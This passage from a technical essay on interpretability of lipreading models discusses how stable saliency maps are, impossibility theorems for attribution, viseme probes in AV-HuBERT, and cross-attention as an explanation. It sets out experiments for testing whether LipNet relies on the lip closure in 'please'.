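Smoothing also makes saliency maps harder to manipulate. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed this by replacing each ReLU, which has a sharp corner, with a rounded version when computing the map. SmoothGrad gave comparable results but took much more computation. Methods that cover parts of the input can also be fragile. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), slight noise barely changed a digit classifier's probabilities but dramatically changed the explanations made by covering parts of the image.

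To check whether a lipreading model's frame scores are stable, one could shift the mouth crop by a pixel, recompress the video or add faint noise, and recompute the 75 scores each time. Following Kiourti and colleagues, one should leave out clips whose log-likelihoods change much. If the highest-scoring frame keeps changing in the remaining clips, it isn't worth interpreting. Frame scores combine thousands of pixels, so they may be steadier than the pixel scores that Ghorbani and colleagues compared, although summing scores did little to improve agreement between separately trained audio models.

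Stability under one saliency method is also weak evidence of stability under another, so a claim that LipNet's maps are stable would have to name the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how much the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlapped most for InceptionV3, at 0.777 compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a similar method, they overlapped most for DenseNet201, at 0.690 compared with 0.643 for InceptionV3.

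### What the impossibility theorem covers

Integrated Gradients is less local than plain gradients, but it can still be a poor basis for claims about the model. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that when an attribution method is both complete and linear, someone who uses its scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than guessing at random. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate parts, the model's scores are the sums of the parts' scores. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, and neural networks easily qualify.

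A small example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the distance between the lips in one frame, scaled so that it is 0 in the baseline clip and 1 in the real clip, and take two models:

$$f_A(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x),\qquad f_B(x)=4\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-6\,\mathrm{relu}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

Both models give 0 for the baseline and 1 for the real clip, so a complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But the slope at $x=1$ is 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$. Opening the lips a little further raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers the output of $f_B$, and the score can't be used to tell them apart. Two ReLUs are enough to cause this problem. Linearity extends it to models that add up the effects of many frames, because each frame's part has the same ambiguity.

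The theorem doesn't directly cover plain gradients or guided backpropagation, because neither is complete. In the example, the plain gradient differs between the models, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. These results support only the claim about sensitivity. In their experiments on images, all the methods they tested performed close to random guessing.

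This result shows that completeness and linearity can't rule out Integrated Gradients misleading someone about a particular trained lipreader, but it doesn't show that the method will. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) raises a different objection, that it is unsurprising that simple scores fail to describe a highly nonlinear model. Its own theorem shows that scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for scoring whole groups, and the frames of one lip closure would be an obvious group to score.

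Correlated features cause another problem when the claim is about LipNet in general rather than one set of trained weights. If one training run relies more on frame 30 and another, equally accurate run relies more on the nearly identical frame 31, no single ranking of the two frames can be right for both networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with such near-duplicates, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. Treating near-identical frames as tied avoids the problem.

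Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. For example, a few hundred edited clips are enough to measure how often LipNet's transcript stops ending in "please" when the closed lips are replaced with slightly open ones. Asking whether LipNet attends to the /p/ is too vague.

### A /p/, or one choice out of four?

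Even if such tests confirm that LipNet relies on the closed-lip frame of "please", the frame might matter for reasons other than the /p/. For example, it also marks the boundary between the digit and the adverb, which could help the network time its letters. To test whether the closed lips themselves matter, one could paste slightly open lips from a neighbouring frame over them. To check whether pasting alone changes the transcript, one could also paste in closed lips from another sentence by the same speaker. If only the open lips change the transcript, the network is using the closure.

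Even this would be much less than general phonetic knowledge. "Please" is the only one of GRID's four adverbs with a sound that requires closed lips, so a network could identify it every time using the rule that closed lips near the end of the clip mean "please". Closed lips also identify "blue" among the colours and "by" among the prepositions, so detecting this one mouth shape is enough to pick out one word in each of three of the six slots.

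A map that peaks at the /p/ may therefore reflect a choice among four words. This is an inference from the grammar rather than a finding about LipNet, and LipNet may not use so simple a rule. Training rewards a higher probability for the right answer even when the network already chooses it, so the network benefits from combining the closure with the spread lips of the vowel and the movement for /z/. These extra cues would help most with speakers who close their lips only briefly.

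Several experiments could settle it:

- *A larger vocabulary.* Train the same architecture on sentences in which "please" competes with "place", "police" and "bees". If closed lips were enough before, the network should now rely more on the later frames of the word.
- *Edited clips.* Put the closed lips from a speaker's "by" just before the same speaker's "soon". With the simple rule, the output would become "please", although the rounded vowel doesn't fit.
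- *New recordings.* Ask speakers to end the sentence with "more". LipNet has probably never had a reason to write it, so an error is likely, but a network that also uses the vowel should not choose "please" as readily as it does for the real word.

One slot in GRID's sentences, the letter, requires finer distinctions. The names of the letters B, D, E and V share a vowel and differ only in how they begin. B starts with closed lips, D with the tongue behind the teeth, E with no consonant, and V with the lower lip against the upper teeth. A phonetician can predict exactly where the evidence for B over V should be. The margin between those two letters is therefore a better target than anything about "please". Replacing the closed lips of a B with the lip and teeth of a V should also change the output, and none of this would require new data.

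### What the errors add

A saliency map describes one clip at a time and can't show which sounds a model confuses, but error counts can. The errors of LipNet's phoneme version stayed almost entirely within visemes. This is better evidence of sensitivity to mouth shape than the two maps are, because the result could easily have been different. A network that relied on head movements, for instance, would have had no particular reason to confuse /p/ with /b/ more than with /s/.

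Many of these errors probably come from the letter slot. B and P are the only two GRID words that can fill the same position and differ only in /b/ versus /p/, and D and T are the only such pair for /d/ and /t/. Assael and colleagues also report that the network confused /aa/ with /ay/, which begin with almost the same vowel in British speech. That would fit the letters R and I. The mistakes thus seem to occur where the grammar allows several words that look alike on the lips.

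The errors therefore reveal little about how the network reads "please", because no other word in its slot looks similar. Some of GRID's phonemes are also hard to separate from its words. For example, the vowel /ae/ occurs only in "at", so a network that outputs /ae/ may have recognised the whole word. The phoneme version's errors can't confirm the maps made from the letter version, because the two networks were trained separately and error counts don't show which frames a network used.

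### Visemes inside AV-HuBERT

Another kind of evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict something from a larger model's internal features. Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) used them to study AV-HuBERT in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*. They used forced alignment to find each phoneme in the LRS3 talks and grouped the phonemes into 14 classes, including silence. They then averaged the features over the middle third of each segment, to reduce the influence of neighbouring sounds, and trained a probe to predict the class.

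| Input to AV-HuBERT | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Video only | 69.45% |
| Video and speech with loud babble | 84.82% |
| Video and clean speech | 93.3% |

The class with /f/ and /v/, in which the lower lip touches the upper teeth, was easy to identify from video. Adding sound improved its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.06 on average. For the class with /k/, /g/, /n/ and /l/, clean sound improved the score by 0.342. When Papadopoulos and Harte plotted the video-only features in two dimensions, that class was poorly clustered, while the one with /p/, /b/ and /m/ separated into clusters. Their model and data differ from LipNet's, but if /l/ is hard to identify from video even for a much larger network, the tongue is a less plausible explanation for LipNet's map of "lay" than the lips are for its map of "please".

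Unlike a saliency map, probing can show, over thousands of examples, that a network's features contain information about visemes. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to write words. The probe's accuracy was highest in the last layer, where each feature draws on the whole clip. By then AV-HuBERT may have largely worked out the word, and the viseme can be deduced from the word. One could test for this by hiding the mouth during the viseme in question, leaving the rest of the sentence visible, and checking whether the probe still works. To show that the network uses the viseme information, one would have to remove it from the features and see whether the transcript gets worse.

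### Attention weights and the maps used to judge them

Models with attention layers compute attention weights whenever they produce a transcript, so using those weights instead of a saliency map would take no extra computation. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested cross-attention, the weights that control how much each time step of the encoded input contributes to each output token, in audio models for English and Italian.

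Papi and colleagues used SPES, a saliency method based on masking, as their standard of comparison. SPES divides the spectrogram into small regions, sets a random half of them to zero and measures how much the probabilities for each token change, repeating this 20,000 times. The researchers took the highest score in each time window, which gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each time step. They then correlated this table with the table of attention weights.

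Averaged over layers, the correlations were mostly between 0.49 and 0.63, which is the basis for the statement that cross-attention captures about half of input relevance. But the share of variation that two quantities have in common is the square of their correlation, which here is 24% to 40%. The remainder may not be due to flaws in the attention weights, since SPES has errors of its own. Papi and colleagues acknowledge this and call SPES a "silver reference".

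The SPES evaluation also included a removal test, which doesn't depend on the correlation. The test deleted the highest-scoring parts of the input in steps and tracked the word error rate, so a higher score means that the ranking found parts the model needed. The full SPES maps scored 91.3, the same maps reduced to one number per time step scored 52.9, and cross-attention scored 41.2. Most of the gap between attention and the full maps therefore comes from frequency detail, which attention weights lack. When both methods give one number per time step, the gap is about 12 points. That comparison still slightly favours SPES, because the removal test sets parts of the input to zero, just as SPES does.

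These results suggest that attention weights are a rough but useful guide to timing. The SPES maps were a better guide, but for the smallest model they took about 27 hours to compute on one graphics processor, compared with two and a half minutes for the transcripts and attention weights. Another limitation of attention weights is that, in lipreaders such as Auto-AVSR, they apply to encoded time steps rather than to single video frames.

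### What maps are good for

The best argument for gradient maps is that they take far less computation than removal tests or Shapley values. Some questions are too large to answer by removal alone. A clip has 2,775 pairs of frames and 67,525 sets of three, so anyone who wants to know which frames work together needs a way to choose which combinations to test first. If a map is bright at the /p/ and the /z/, a researcher can start by replacing those two together, and a wrong guess wastes little computation.

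Maps can also expose gross errors. A face detector might fail on some clips and crop to a cheek, or a recording studio might leave a clock in the corner of its videos. Error rates might not reveal either problem if the test clips have the same flaw. A researcher who looks through a few hundred maps could notice that the brightest pixels are on the clock, or that the map for "please" peaks before the speaker opens their mouth.

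If the clock is dark on the saliency map, the network may still use it, because gradients can vanish when the network is confident. The clock could also be bright even though the network doesn't use it, like the square patterns in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. But it takes only a few minutes to check by covering the clock and measuring the error rate again, and without the map researchers might not have thought to try this.
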